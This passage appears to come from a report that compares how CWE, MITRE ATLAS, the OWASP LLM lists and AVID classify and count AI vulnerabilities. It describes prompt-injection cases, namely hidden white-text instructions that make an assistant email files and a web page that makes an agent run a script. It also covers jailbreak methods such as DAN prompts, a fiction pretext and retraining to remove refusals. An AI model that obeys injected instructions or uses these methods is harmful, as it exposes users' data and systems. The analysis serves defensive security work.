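For stack-based overflows, the frequency is (60 − 10) ÷ (110 − 10), or 0.5, and the severity is (8 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2), or 0.75. Multiplying them together and by 100 gives a score of 37.5. Cross-site scripting ranks first because its frequency outweighs its lower severity. The formula gives the rarest weakness a score of zero however severe it is, so a zero does not mean that the weakness is harmless.

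If an analyst puts both types of overflow under one broader entry, that entry has 100 records with an average CVSS score of 8, which gives it a frequency of 0.9 and a danger score of 67.5. Buffer overflows then rank as the most dangerous weakness, although no flaw has been added or removed.

MITRE used to do something similar every year. The National Vulnerability Database, a US government service that adds information to CVE records, labelled them from a limited selection of CWE entries. For earlier editions of the Top 25, MITRE moved any label outside this selection to the closest more general entry in it, or left the label out if there was none (MITRE, 2025). For the 2025 edition, MITRE used the labels as given.

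The change in method affected the ranking. CWE-269, which covers programs that mishandle users' privileges, had 219 CVE records in the 2025 data. MITRE (2025) calculated that it would have had 633 if records labelled with the entries directly under it had been counted as CWE-269, probably enough to keep it in the Top 25. The general entry for memory-buffer errors, CWE-119, fell from 20th place to 39th, according to MITRE's (2025) list of weaknesses that just missed the Top 25. Three more specific entries, for classic, stack-based and heap-based buffer overflows, entered the Top 25 that year. Some of this may reflect real changes in software, but comparing 2024 with 2025 cannot separate those from the effect of the new method.

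In its 2023 method, MITRE (2023) also counted both weaknesses in a chain as if a CNA had listed them separately, so one vulnerability could add to two totals. The ranking still helps developers decide what to prevent first, but it is much less reliable as evidence that one weakness is becoming more common while another declines.

### The entries for AI

The April 2026 selection lists four weaknesses as specific to AI. The other 13 are ordinary mistakes that also occur in AI products, such as missing authorization checks. MITRE notes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from ordinary mistakes like these.

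CWE-1039 applies to systems that recognize things, such as objects in a photograph or words in a recording. A system has this weakness if it does not properly detect or handle inputs that someone has altered to make it recognize the wrong thing. For example, it might label a picture of a cat as a dog after someone changes a few pixels. CWE-1039 is a class, so it covers many sorts of input and many ways of altering them.

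CWE-1426 covers applications that use a generative model's output without properly checking it against the "intended security, content, or privacy policy". One program for using ChatGPT checked what users typed but not what the model returned, which led to cross-site scripting. Developers may also overestimate how well input filters and the model's training protect them, according to CVE Find's copy of the entry, *Détail du CWE-1426* (2024). CNAs have rarely used the label, and GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists only three CVE records with it.

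MITRE added CWE-1434 in September 2025. It covers models whose settings make them produce too many wrong or unexpected outputs. One such setting, temperature, controls how much chance affects the choice of each word.

The entry closest to jailbreaks is CWE-1427. Members of the public sent MITRE suggestions about prompt injection in March and August 2023, and Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted an entry in June 2024. MITRE added it in version 4.16 that November. MITRE revised the entry's relationships in version 4.20, the April 2026 release that also introduced the AI selection, and revised its examples in version 5.0. The entry is still a special case of command injection.

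MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model "fail to distinguish between user-supplied inputs and developer provided system directives". MITRE lists "prompt injection" as an alternative, attack-oriented term for this weakness, as it does "SQL injection" for CWE-89.

MITRE's first example is a program that explains the difference between two CWE entries. The user supplies two entry numbers, and the program inserts them into a question for a chatbot. An attacker can add an instruction after the second number, telling the chatbot to ignore everything before it and write a pirate poem about parrots. To prevent this, the program should accept only "CWE-" followed by digits. The flaw is very similar to SQL injection, and in both cases there is a line of code that someone can fix.

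In the second example, a joke-telling assistant has a secret code in its instructions, and a user gets the code by asking about it. This is harder to fix than the first example because the user has to be able to type ordinary sentences, so the program cannot simply reject everything except digits. MITRE suggests telling the assistant to refuse such requests, but warns that nobody can confirm that this has eliminated the problem without thorough testing and continuous monitoring. Keeping the secret out of the instructions would be safer.

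### Two cases for CWE-1427

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarize a report from another company. The report contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to email the employee's files to a stranger, and the assistant follows it.

This case fits most of the entry. The product builds its prompt partly from outside data, and the model treats part of that data as an instruction. MITRE warns that material from external sources such as Wikipedia may be malicious. Its advice on labelling is less clear. MITRE tells CNAs to use the label for improper neutralization when the program generates the prompt, but adds that another weakness might be the root cause if the main concern is a third-party source that the program should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". This case is indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in something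 the application reads rather than in a message from the user.

CWE-1427 is still a reasonable label, because the hidden sentence could do no harm if the model treated the report only as material to summarize. A CNA could also add CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data, and the one vulnerability would then count toward the totals for two weaknesses. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in the vulnerability database of Luxembourg's incident response centre, shows that a CNA gave both labels to a similar flaw in November 2026.

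In the second case, a user asks a chatbot for instructions for making a weapon, and the chatbot refuses. The user says the instructions are for a novel, keeps pressing, and eventually gets them.

Parts of CWE-1427 seem broad enough to include this case. MITRE's list of possible consequences includes output that the model's designer would not have wanted, such as racial slurs. MITRE also says that the weakness can arise when training does not account for malicious inputs. The entry describes users overriding the developer's instructions, which would have happened here if those instructions had told the chatbot not to discuss weapons.

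But suppose the refusal came entirely from the model's training. The prompt then contains no developer's instruction for the user to override. Even if the application clearly marked the user's message as such and the model treated it that way, the conversation would end the same way, so better construction of the prompt would not have helped. MITRE explains CWE-1427 partly by saying that language models treat all instructions as legitimate, whereas refusal training is meant to make a model reject some of them. The weakness is that this training failed when the user rephrased the request.

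CWE-1427 therefore does not fit the second case. MITRE's labelling advice supports this conclusion, since it lists jailbreaking as another concern that may have a different root cause, but it does not specify which weakness that would be.

The other AI entries fill only part of the gap. CWE-1426 fits if the chatbot's application should have checked the model's answer before showing it. This entry places the fault in the application, so it does not cover a model that someone runs on their own computer without one. CWE-1039 fits if the user disguised a harmful request well enough to get past a filter meant to recognize it. It fits less well when a model recognized the request as harmful, refused it, and then complied. CWE-1434 would apply only if bad settings caused the failure.

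Protection Mechanism Failure (CWE-693), a pillar at the top of CWE, could cover a model's failure to refuse, but it could also cover a failed safeguard in almost any other kind of product. CWE has no base entry for safeguards that depend on how a person phrases a request. MITRE could object that a base entry should support specific methods of prevention, and that no known method prevents all jailbreaks. This objection is weak, because CWE-1427 is a base entry even though nobody can fully confirm a fix for its second example.

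CWE does not require a weakness to be in a line of code. MITRE defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, and accepts that the behaviour may come from design, code, configuration or, as in a trained model, data. Separating the mistake from the attack is harder. MITRE said in April 2026 that this was still difficult for AI and that its working group had discussed it many times. "The model can be jailbroken" describes only a successful attack. A CWE entry would have to describe the developers' mistake in terms that would let them recognize it in another model.

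### How reliable the labels are

The totals for each weakness depend on people choosing the right labels, and they often do not. In a May 2026 podcast about the Top 25, MITRE's staff discussed common labelling problems, especially choosing overly broad or discouraged entries when more specific ones exist. They also advised CNAs to describe the underlying weakness, not just its impact. For example, many different mistakes can let an attacker run code.

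MITRE does not always check the labels it uses. It ranked weaknesses from 182 CVE records for its companion list on exploited flaws, relying on public labels and information from CNAs without analysing each record independently.

AI could help assign CWE labels, but the available evidence suggests that it is not yet reliable enough to do it alone. Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research on this at the July 2026 forum on AI and vulnerability discovery. According to the CVE Program's notes, the language models he tested were better at telling whether code was vulnerable than at naming the exact CWE entry. They might identify the right family of weakness but choose the wrong entry within it. He concluded that models can narrow the possible labels but should not be used to make the final choice.

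Okeke marked the models' answers against labels from the National Vulnerability Database, which he took from the SecVulEval collection, and he acknowledged that the labels might contain errors. A model that disagreed with a label could therefore have been right. His result is evidence that models' answers differ from existing labels on specific entries, but it does not show how often either is wrong.

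If records with the wrong CWE entry are usually still in the right broad class, totals for broad classes will be more accurate than totals for base entries. A count of injection flaws, for example, may be fairly accurate even if many records confuse command injection with code injection. But MITRE prefers base entries for good reasons, and a developer deciding which of those two flaws to prevent needs the less reliable counts for base entries.

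Other mistakes put a flaw under an unrelated weakness. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page on vuln.today, a site that collects CVE records, lists 17 records for CWE-1427, including CVE-2026-106020. That flaw lets an attacker make building-management software from Johnson Controls load a malicious file by placing it where the program looks first, and the description mentions no language model. CWE-427 covers this kind of flaw, so someone probably typed an extra "1". One such error would hardly affect a count of several thousand SQL injection flaws, but here it makes up about 6% of the records.

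## Techniques and ranked risks: MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications

CWE has no entry that fits a model whose refusal training fails when a user rephrases a request, partly because it is hard to say what mistake the developers made. ATLAS entries describe what attackers do, so MITRE could give jailbreaks an entry without deciding whether the fault lies in a model's training, a filter or an application. Entries in the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications are broader, since each is a risk that can include several mistakes, attacks and harms. Neither ATLAS nor the OWASP list records flaws in particular products.

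### Tactics and techniques

MITRE launched ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems) in 2020 and built it with Microsoft and other companies, according to BUBT, a Bangladeshi university. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how attackers behave in ordinary computer networks.

Both catalogues are tables, or matrices. Each column is a tactic, a goal an attacker has at some stage, such as getting into a system or stealing data from it. The entries in a column are techniques, the methods of reaching that goal. Some techniques have more specific versions, called sub-techniques. A technique that serves two goals appears in two columns.

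The Execution column covers techniques for getting malicious code or instructions to run. Trend Micro's *MITRE ATLASとは何か* (2025), a Japanese guide to the matrix, describes several of them. In User Execution, the attacker relies on someone opening a malicious document or running unsafe code that came with an AI component. In Command and Scripting Interpreter, the attacker abuses a program that runs commands or scripts. Both would be familiar to network defenders, and ATT&CK has techniques with the same names. LLM Prompt Injection, in the same column, is specific to AI.

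Most of the tactics also come from ATT&CK. *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a comparison of the two by the security company Vectra AI, identifies only two tactics as specific to AI: gaining access to the target's model and staging an attack on it. MITRE also links techniques to mitigations. One mitigation for prompt injection is to keep logs that can show whether anyone has sent the model unsafe prompts.

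The best argument for listing techniques is that testers can reuse them. A CVE entry for a flaw in one company's email assistant is of little help to a company testing a different assistant, but the technique of hiding an instruction in an incoming message is worth trying on both.

The April 2025 version of ATLAS had 15 tactics and 68 techniques, by Trend Micro's count. Version 5.4.0, from February 2026, had 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 56 sub-techniques, according to a note that a user submitted to CIRCL's vulnerability database. The 16 additional techniques were not necessarily newly invented, because a new entry can describe an old method that MITRE had not yet documented. Counting sub-techniques as well raises the later version's total from 84 to 140.

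### One event, several techniques

MITRE keeps a separate list of case studies, each describing a real attack or an exercise by researchers and the techniques used at each step. Vectra AI counted 42 case studies.

One exercise, "OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection", is dated 3 February 2026. OpenClaw is an AI agent, a program in which a language model can act on the user's computer as well as answer questions. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that hidden instructions in a web page could make OpenClaw silently run a malicious script.

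The attack begins when OpenClaw reads the page and treats part of it as an order. This is Indirect, a sub-technique of LLM Prompt Injection. OpenClaw then runs the script, for which the closest match in the Execution column is Command and Scripting Interpreter. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS entries, lists the case under both Indirect and Direct, the sub-technique for text that the attacker gives the model personally. The second listing probably refers to orders that the attacker could send after taking control of OpenClaw, a practice known in security as "command and control".

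The exercise therefore adds one case study to the list but appears under at least two sub-techniques, so adding up the cases listed under every technique would count it more than once. The exercise adds no new techniques, since MITRE already had entries for these methods.

CVE normally gives a single ID to flaws that do harm only in combination. But a defender using ATLAS benefits from seeing each step separately, because each is a chance to stop the attack. A filter might catch the hidden text, and if it doesn't, a rule against running downloaded scripts might still prevent the damage.

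### How ATLAS divides jailbreaks and prompt injection

ATLAS has one technique for jailbreaks, LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054). MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, a copy of the entry in its catalogue of defences, describes getting a model to override its "safety/alignment behaviors and/or guardrails" and produce outputs it is meant to withhold. MITRE links the technique to two tactics. Under Defense Evasion, the attacker gets past the guardrails to obtain information or harmful content. Under Privilege Escalation, the attacker gets the model to use tools or take actions on their behalf. Someone who counted the cells of the ATLAS matrix would therefore count jailbreaking twice.

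The technique covers both prompts and changes to the model itself. Some of the works that MITRE cites for it, as PromptRiskDB reproduces them, describe prompts such as "DAN", which tells ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. Others describe cheaply retraining a model until it stops refusing, or finding and removing the part of its internal activity that produces refusals.

These methods need different defences. A company that offers a model only through its own website can filter prompts, and its users cannot access the weights. A filter is useless against someone who has downloaded the weights and retrained the model on their own computer. ATLAS has a single entry for both cases, and all 400 jailbreaks in the earlier example would fall under it.

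MITRE divided prompt injection more finely. LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) has three sub-techniques:

| Sub-technique | How the attack works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE's *Direct* (AML.T0051.000) | The attacker enters the text as a user of the model | A customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions |
| MITRE's *Indirect* (AML.T0051.001) | The model takes in the text from another source, such as a website or database | A report contains an instruction in white text on a white background |
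| MITRE's *Triggered* (AML.T0051.002) | A user's action or an event in the victim's system sets off the injection | An instruction hidden in a calendar entry takes effect when an assistant prepares the day's schedule |

The three categories overlap because MITRE distinguishes Direct from Indirect by the route the text takes, but Triggered from both by what activates it. The instruction in the calendar is indirect as well as triggered, since it reaches the assistant from another source.

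These entries suggest that MITRE splits a technique when attackers in different positions would carry it out differently. A direct injection requires access to the model as a user, while an indirect one requires only a place to leave text that the model will read. By the same reasoning, MITRE could split LLM Jailbreak, since some jailbreaks require a chat window and others require the model's weights. An earlier version of the entry, as copied on another website in insidejob's *LLM Jailbreak*, distinguished white-box jailbreaks, in which the attacker works directly on the model, from black-box ones, in which the attacker has less access, but MITRE kept both in one technique. One reason to keep them together is that both attackers want a model that no longer refuses.

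The entries show no test as definite as CVE's, which is whether flaws can be fixed independently. If MITRE split LLM Jailbreak into five sub-techniques, ATLAS would have five more entries even though attackers had no new methods.

MITRE has also changed what AML.T0054 covers, while keeping the identifier and the number of entries the same. The earlier version described a model that "will freely respond to user input", without any restrictions. A trick that obtained one forbidden answer and then stopped working would hardly have fitted that description. It fits the newer version, which covers outputs that the model is meant to withhold.

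### Techniques that no longer work on a given model

ATLAS can keep listing a technique after a model has become resistant to it. In June 2026, the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's model Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around its safeguards. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that Anthropic then trained a filter that blocks the method in over 99% of cases, and that CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, verified this. A CVE record for ordinary software can name the fixed version. ATLAS's LLM Jailbreak entry has no equivalent, so a reader cannot use it to find out whether a given method still works on a given model.

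MITRE's partial answer is to grade techniques by maturity. CTID, a MITRE centre that works with industry on ATLAS, added a filter for these grades. LLM Jailbreak is graded "demonstrated", meaning it has worked in research or controlled environments. LLM Prompt Injection is graded "realized", meaning attackers have used it in real incidents, according to PromptRiskDB. The grades show how strong the evidence is that a technique has worked somewhere, but they don't measure how common it is, since people have publicly shared jailbreak prompts like DAN for years.

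A grade also doesn't show which models are still vulnerable, so the objection is sound if someone uses ATLAS as a list of current flaws. It is much weaker if they use ATLAS to plan tests. A method that fails on one model is still worth trying, because it may work on another model or on the next version of the same one.

### How OWASP ranks its risks

OWASP's list for developers is much shorter, and each entry has an explanation, examples of attacks and suggested defences. OWASP is developing a separate system, AIVSS, to score specific instances of these risks.

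The first version appeared on 1 August 2023 and a minor revision followed that October. The 2025 edition came out in November 2024, according to the revision history in OWASP (2024). The current edition is the *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August 2026.

Hundreds of practitioners contribute to the list and vote on which risks matter most. The ranking in the first two editions depended on their judgement alone. One objection is that a vote measures what experts worry about, which may differ from what goes wrong. Some contributors also have a commercial interest in the result. For example, Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI, contributes to the list, according to OWASP (2026).

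OWASP addressed the first problem in the 2026 edition by comparing the vote with a record of incidents. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the project's leaders collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, then built classifiers, programs that sorted the incidents by risk. About 86% of the incidents, or 6,639, had enough detail to sort. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

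The choice of weights can decide the order. Suppose that three invented risks each receive a score out of 100 from the vote and another from the incidents:

| Risk | Vote | Incidents | Vote weighted 75%, incidents 25% | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely feared, seldom recorded | 95 | 5 | 72.5 | 50 |
| Moderate on both | 50 | 40 | 47.5 | 45 |
| Seldom feared, often recorded | 25 | 95 | 42.5 | 60 |

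The first risk's score in the fourth column is 0.75 × 95 + 0.25 × 5 = 72.5. With equal weights, the risk at the bottom moves to the top, even though the votes and recorded incidents are the same.

Two of OWASP's real risks resemble the extremes in this example. Prompt injection came first in the vote and in the final ranking, but on incidents alone it would not have made the top ten. Misinformation, meaning false or unsupported output that seems credible enough for someone to act on, came near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and finished seventh.

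The project's leaders attribute the low incident count for prompt injection to good defences. They say developers work hard to stop it, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. This may be right, but it is hard to test, because a low count could also mean that the danger is smaller than practitioners believe. OWASP treats many incidents of misinformation as evidence of a high risk and few incidents of prompt injection as evidence of strong defences, so almost any count could be read as supporting the vote.

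Another possible explanation is that when a hidden instruction makes an assistant send private files to a stranger, whoever reports the incident may describe only the leak. A classifier could then reasonably file it under sensitive information disclosure. Counts of attempted attacks would help distinguish between these explanations, but vulnerability databases record only flaws.

OWASP's leaders defend giving the vote more weight by calling the list a consensus product. They did not want one noisy year of incident data to override practitioners' judgement. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years there was enough data to influence the decision. When the list began, he said, the risks were purely theoretical. A list based only on incidents would have omitted them.

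This is a good reason to publish a ranking based on votes, but the ranking is still not a measurement. Experts also disagree about particular entries. Excessive agency, or giving an AI system more functions, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth place to third, with support from both the vote and the incidents. But Larry Maccherone, who runs the software company Lumenize, argued that AI systems need enough agency to find and repair their own security flaws, so restricting them could make them less secure.

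### Why there are always ten

OWASP has changed what several entries cover, but every edition has had ten. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells tests for AI agents, traces the entries across the three editions. These are the main changes to their boundaries and names:

| 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model Denial of Service, and Model Theft | Unbounded Consumption | Unbounded Consumption |
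| Insecure Plugin Design | Split between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain | Split between Excessive Agency and Supply Chain |
| Training Data Poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning |
| Overreliance | Misinformation | Misinformation |
| No entry | System Prompt Leakage | Hidden Context Exposure |
| No entry | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |

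Between 2023 and 2025, OWASP merged two entries into other entries on the list. Model theft, in which someone copies a model, became part of Unbounded Consumption, which covers uncontrolled use of a model. OWASP made this change because an attacker can copy a model by sending it an enormous number of requests. The second entry, Insecure Plugin Design, covered flaws in the tools that an application connects to a model. OWASP moved concerns about what a tool may do to Excessive Agency, and concerns about where it came from to Supply Chain.

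This left room for two new entries. System Prompt Leakage covers attackers obtaining the developer's hidden instructions. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses covers the search systems that many applications use to choose documents for a model to read. Model theft and insecure plugins still occurred, but OWASP had redrawn the entries to keep the total at ten.

In 2026, OWASP kept the same ten categories but widened some of them. Prompt Injection now includes instructions hidden in images or audio, and Improper Output Handling includes insecure code written by AI assistants. According to Respan, OWASP thought that adding thin categories would fragment the list for no gain. This makes sense for a list that developers are meant to remember, but it also means that the number of entries doesn't show how many flaws, or even kinds of flaw, exist, because the list can stay at ten however many new kinds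 researchers find.

The fixed length also makes changes in rank hard to interpret. Improper Output Handling, in which an application passes a model's output to another program without checking it, fell from fifth place to tenth even though OWASP had widened the category. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, by HackerDNA, a company that runs security courses, adds that web developers already know how to fix this kind of flaw. Neither explanation implies that the flaw has become less common.

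Unlike CVE and ATLAS identifiers, OWASP's numbers give an entry's rank in one edition, so they change when the ranking does. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and means Unbounded Consumption in the 2026 edition, so a test report that mentions LLM06 without a year is ambiguous. The ATLAS identifier AML.T0054 still means jailbreaking, even though MITRE rewrote the entry.

### Jailbreaking in the OWASP list

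OWASP has no separate entry for jailbreaks. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* calls jailbreaking "a form of prompt injection" in which the attacker's inputs make the model "disregard its safety protocols entirely". Taken literally, "entirely" would exclude a jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer from a model that still refuses every other forbidden request.

IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* instead calls prompt injection and jailbreaking "two distinct techniques", though it accepts that attackers can use either to help with the other. ATLAS also has separate entries for them. The disagreement is partly about whose intentions count. OWASP defines prompt injection as input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. This covers most jailbreaks of a company's chatbot, but not the earlier case of someone who jailbreaks a model on their own computer,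 where there is no application developer. That gap matters little to OWASP's intended readers, who build applications, but it makes the list a poor basis for counting jailbreaks in general.

OWASP's definition is also broader than ATLAS's in that it includes unintentional direct prompt injections, as when an ordinary user happens to type something that makes the model misbehave. OWASP can include these because it lists risks to applications, which do not require an attacker. ATLAS describes the actions of adversaries, so an accident would not count as a technique.

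Putting jailbreaks under prompt injection also combines problems that different people have to fix. Application developers can reduce prompt injection by changing how they instruct the model and handle its inputs. Preventing jailbreaks, according to OWASP, requires "ongoing updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms", which usually only the model's supplier can make. If OWASP applied CVE's test of whether flaws can be fixed independently, it would have a strong reason to separate the two.

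The two catalogues also classify retraining differently. ATLAS treats retraining a downloaded model until it stops refusing as a jailbreak, because the attacker has modified the weights. OWASP's 2026 edition puts it under Data and Model Poisoning, which now includes using the tuning process to remove safety behaviour. ATLAS's LLM Jailbreak therefore overlaps with two OWASP entries but is equivalent to neither. An OWASP appendix maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and CWE, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), and AVID also borrows categories from outside lists. Such mappings help people find related entries, but they cannot be used to convert one catalogue's total into another's.

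### The separate list for agents

In December 2025, OWASP published a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. While the original list covers a model as a component of an application, the new one covers a model as an actor that can use tools, remember things between sessions and cause further events. Its entries are numbered ASI01 to ASI10.

The same hidden instruction can therefore belong in either list. If it makes a chatbot give a misleading summary of a web page, it is Prompt Injection in the original list. If it makes an agent abandon its task and work for the attacker, it also fits ASI01, Agent Goal Hijacking. OWASP acknowledges that many real incidents lie near the boundary between the lists and advises people to read both.

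In an earlier example, an email assistant obeyed a hidden instruction and forwarded the user's inbox. In OWASP's original list, the hidden instruction is Prompt Injection, the assistant's ability to send mail without approval is Excessive Agency, and the result is Sensitive Information Disclosure. The incident also fits Agent Goal Hijacking in the second list. It therefore matches four of OWASP's twenty entries, although a single change, such as requiring the user to approve each outgoing message, might have prevented it.

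## Two-level registries: the AI Vulnerability Database and AI flaw reports

ATLAS and the OWASP list describe attacks and risks in general, so neither is much use to someone who wants to know how a particular model fails and what the evidence is. The founders of the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) tried to put general failures and the evidence for them in one registry with two levels. AVID originally defined a vulnerability, the upper level, as "high-level evidence of an AI failure mode", and a report, the lower level, as one example of a vulnerability occurring, backed by some evaluation. Several reports can belong to one vulnerability.

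A two-level registry suits AI because one bad answer proves little about a model. A programmer can see an SQL injection flaw by reading the line of code that builds the command. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, so the evidence usually comes from tests, and each test covers only some inputs. A company choosing a model wants to know whether it is biased against women and doesn't want to read twenty sets of test scores to find out, but a researcher who doubts the answer needs those scores.

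AVID's founders compared their design to the AI Incident Database, a separate collection of harms caused by AI that groups several reports under one incident. The comparison is only partly apt. Newspaper articles belong to the same incident if they describe the same event, and a reader can usually check this from the date and place. But two AVID reports can describe different tests by different people, so someone has to judge whether both tests reveal the same failure.

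AVID's *Base Classes* divides reports into four types, according to how quantitative the evidence is:

| Type | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | A qualitative judgement from one sample or a few | ChatGPT links the wrong authors to papers |
| Advisory | A qualitative judgement from several incidents | ChatGPT fails to follow rules about which words to use |
| Measurement | Data and a metric | One automated scan of one model |
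| Detection | A measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical | Gender bias in a BERT model |

### One vulnerability with two reports

The first vulnerability in AVID, numbered AVID-2022-V001, is gender bias in bert-base-uncased, a version of the language model BERT that Google released in 2018. BERT predicts the missing word in a sentence. According to AVID (2022), bert-base-uncased's completions perpetuate negative social and professional stereotypes of women.

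Two reports support the entry. R0001 uses HONEST, which measures how often a model completes sentences with hurtful words. R0003 uses WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in various professions. The model fills in the pronouns, and a biased model might choose "he" for a doctor and "she" for a nurse. AVID (2022) describes the bias on this test as significant.

The entry doesn't state a rule for grouping the two reports, but both cover the same model, task and kind of harm. They differ in the metric and the data. AVID counts the same gender bias in another model, xlm-roberta-base, as a separate vulnerability, V002, although two further reports describe the same two tests on that model.

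AVID's older documentation uses V001 as its example and names the supporting reports as R0001 and R0002, but in the database R0002 concerns xlm-roberta-base. The next entry, V003, follows a different rule, covering "multiple fairness harms" in the model gpt-neo-125M, whereas V001 covers only gender bias.

CVE's test of independent fixability might have split V001, because developers could perhaps train BERT to stop producing hurtful words without stopping it from choosing pronouns by stereotype. AVID's founders grouped the reports by their shared harm, which is easier to establish than whether the two problems can be fixed separately.

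### The same word at a different level

AVID's founders described their vulnerabilities as being "in line with the NIST CVEs", meaning the CVE records in the US National Vulnerability Database. V001 resembles a CVE entry in that it concerns one model, as a CVE entry concerns one product. But a CVE vulnerability must be exploitable in a way that harms security, and BERT can write "she" for a nurse without anyone attacking it. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explicitly includes unintentional failures, such as bias, poor-quality data and a model's oversensitivity to small changes in its input.

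AVID's and CVE's definitions of a vulnerability have since diverged further. AVID's *Database* now describes a vulnerability as "a recurring failure mode" and a report as "one concrete occurrence with supporting evidence". A CVE entry can describe one mistake in one program, even if no other programmer has ever made it.

AVID now also enters CVE records as reports. One, CVE-2024-10954, describes a flaw in GPT Academic, a program that connects language models to tools for academic work (AVID, 2026). A plugin ran model-written code without isolating it from the rest of the server, so an attacker could use a prompt to run code there. The flaw is a vulnerability in CVE's count and one occurrence of a failure in AVID's.

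Suppose AVID later grouped this report with others about programs that run a model's code without isolating it. The resulting AVID vulnerability would cover many products and describe a mistake their developers shared. It would be much closer to a CWE weakness than to a CVE vulnerability, so the numbers of "vulnerabilities" in CVE and AVID would measure different things.

### Security, ethics and performance

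AVID classifies failures by effect and by stage of development. AVID's *Taxonomy Library* divides effects into three domains (security, ethics and performance), each with numbered categories and subcategories. For example, gender bias in BERT has the tag E0101, for group fairness. The six stages run from understanding the business problem (L01) to deployment (L06). A vulnerability can also concern a dataset, a model, a whole system or a combination of these.

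An entry can have more than one of these tags. One early entry is about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016. AVID tagged it as a security failure, because attackers had poisoned the data the chatbot learned from, and as two ethical failures, unfairness to groups and toxicity. Adding up the entries under each subcategory would therefore count Tay three times.

At first every record used this taxonomy. AVID now treats it as one of several that people can apply to the same records, along with ATLAS techniques, CVSS scores and an organisation's own categories. This is a sensible way to handle disagreement about classification, since a security team and a policy team can sort the same evidence differently, but it doesn't settle how many failures the evidence represents.

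### What AVID contains

AVID began with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports. If each report belonged to only one vulnerability, at least eight vulnerabilities had no report. In late March 2026, the database listed about 740 reports and 40 vulnerabilities.

This was partly deliberate. Majumdar announced in *What's New in AVID* in 2026 that the project would cover only general-purpose AI, such as language models, the applications built on them and the tools for building them. It would keep its older records but add no new vulnerabilities for now, because the field had not agreed on what an AI vulnerability was. All new submissions would remain reports.

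People can submit a failure through a form or propose a record directly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Under the procedure in AVID's *Community*, the team reviews each report and places it in a new or existing vulnerability, but the project has suspended that last step. Software can now do much of the work of writing reports. AVID's software can import a CVE record from its number, and an AI agent can turn a web page into a draft report. garak's *Reporting hits* describes a program that automatically builds AVID reports from the results of garak, a free tool that sends test prompts to a language model and checks the replies.

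The titles of the reports in the March list show where they came from:

| Content | Reports |
|---|---|
| garak scans, each of one model with one set of prompts | 511 |
| Imported CVE records | 93 |
| Jailbreaks, mostly of several models at once | 63 |
| Other reports, including benchmark results and flaws in AI coding tools | 73 |

About 69% of the reports therefore come from garak scans of only six models. Five of the models have 88 reports each, one for every probe (garak's term for a set of prompts), and the sixth has 71. Scanning a seventh model in the same way would add another 88 reports, regardless of how safe it was. Report numbers for 2026 had reached at least 1,462 by early May, when AVID (2026) listed another flaw in GPT Academic.

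A large number of reports is also weak evidence of many failures. Under AVID's definition, a measurement needs data and a metric, but the result doesn't have to be bad. Only a detection has to pass a threshold or statistical test, and all five detections in the March list date from 2022. The total mainly reflects how much testing people have done and sent to AVID.

The imported CVE records are easier to interpret because each normally keeps the boundaries that a CNA gave it. AVID has seven reports on DB-GPT, a program for using language models with databases, and each has its own CVE number. Two of them have the same title, "Arbitrary File Write". Two reports on OpenClaw also share a title but have different CVE numbers. The flaws in each pair may be very similar, or someone may have copied a title onto the wrong record. A working upper level would let readers see similar flaws together without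 losing their separate numbers.

Many of these flaws have little to do with how models behave. The record from May concerns a server that trusted data sent by its users, a familiar mistake in web software. AVID included a note explaining that the record belonged in a database of AI failures because the server provides an interface for AI models.

### How much one entry covers

The older vulnerabilities vary widely in scope. One is a single event, the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car in Arizona. Another is a "collection" of malfunctions in surgical robots. A third covers an attack on the translation services of Google, Microsoft and Systran, three products that could each have had their own CVE ID. AVID now labels its records from before 2025 as legacy entries, but it lists no newer vulnerabilities.

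Sometimes the two levels describe the same thing. A report from 2023 and a vulnerability are both titled "ChatGPT fails to follow lexical constraints", so the second level adds only another number. The second level is more useful when the vulnerability describes a wider problem than what someone saw. For example, one report describes ChatGPT linking the wrong authors to papers. A corresponding vulnerability, that ChatGPT "generates false or incomplete references to scientific literature", could also cover a later report of an invented title or a wrong date.

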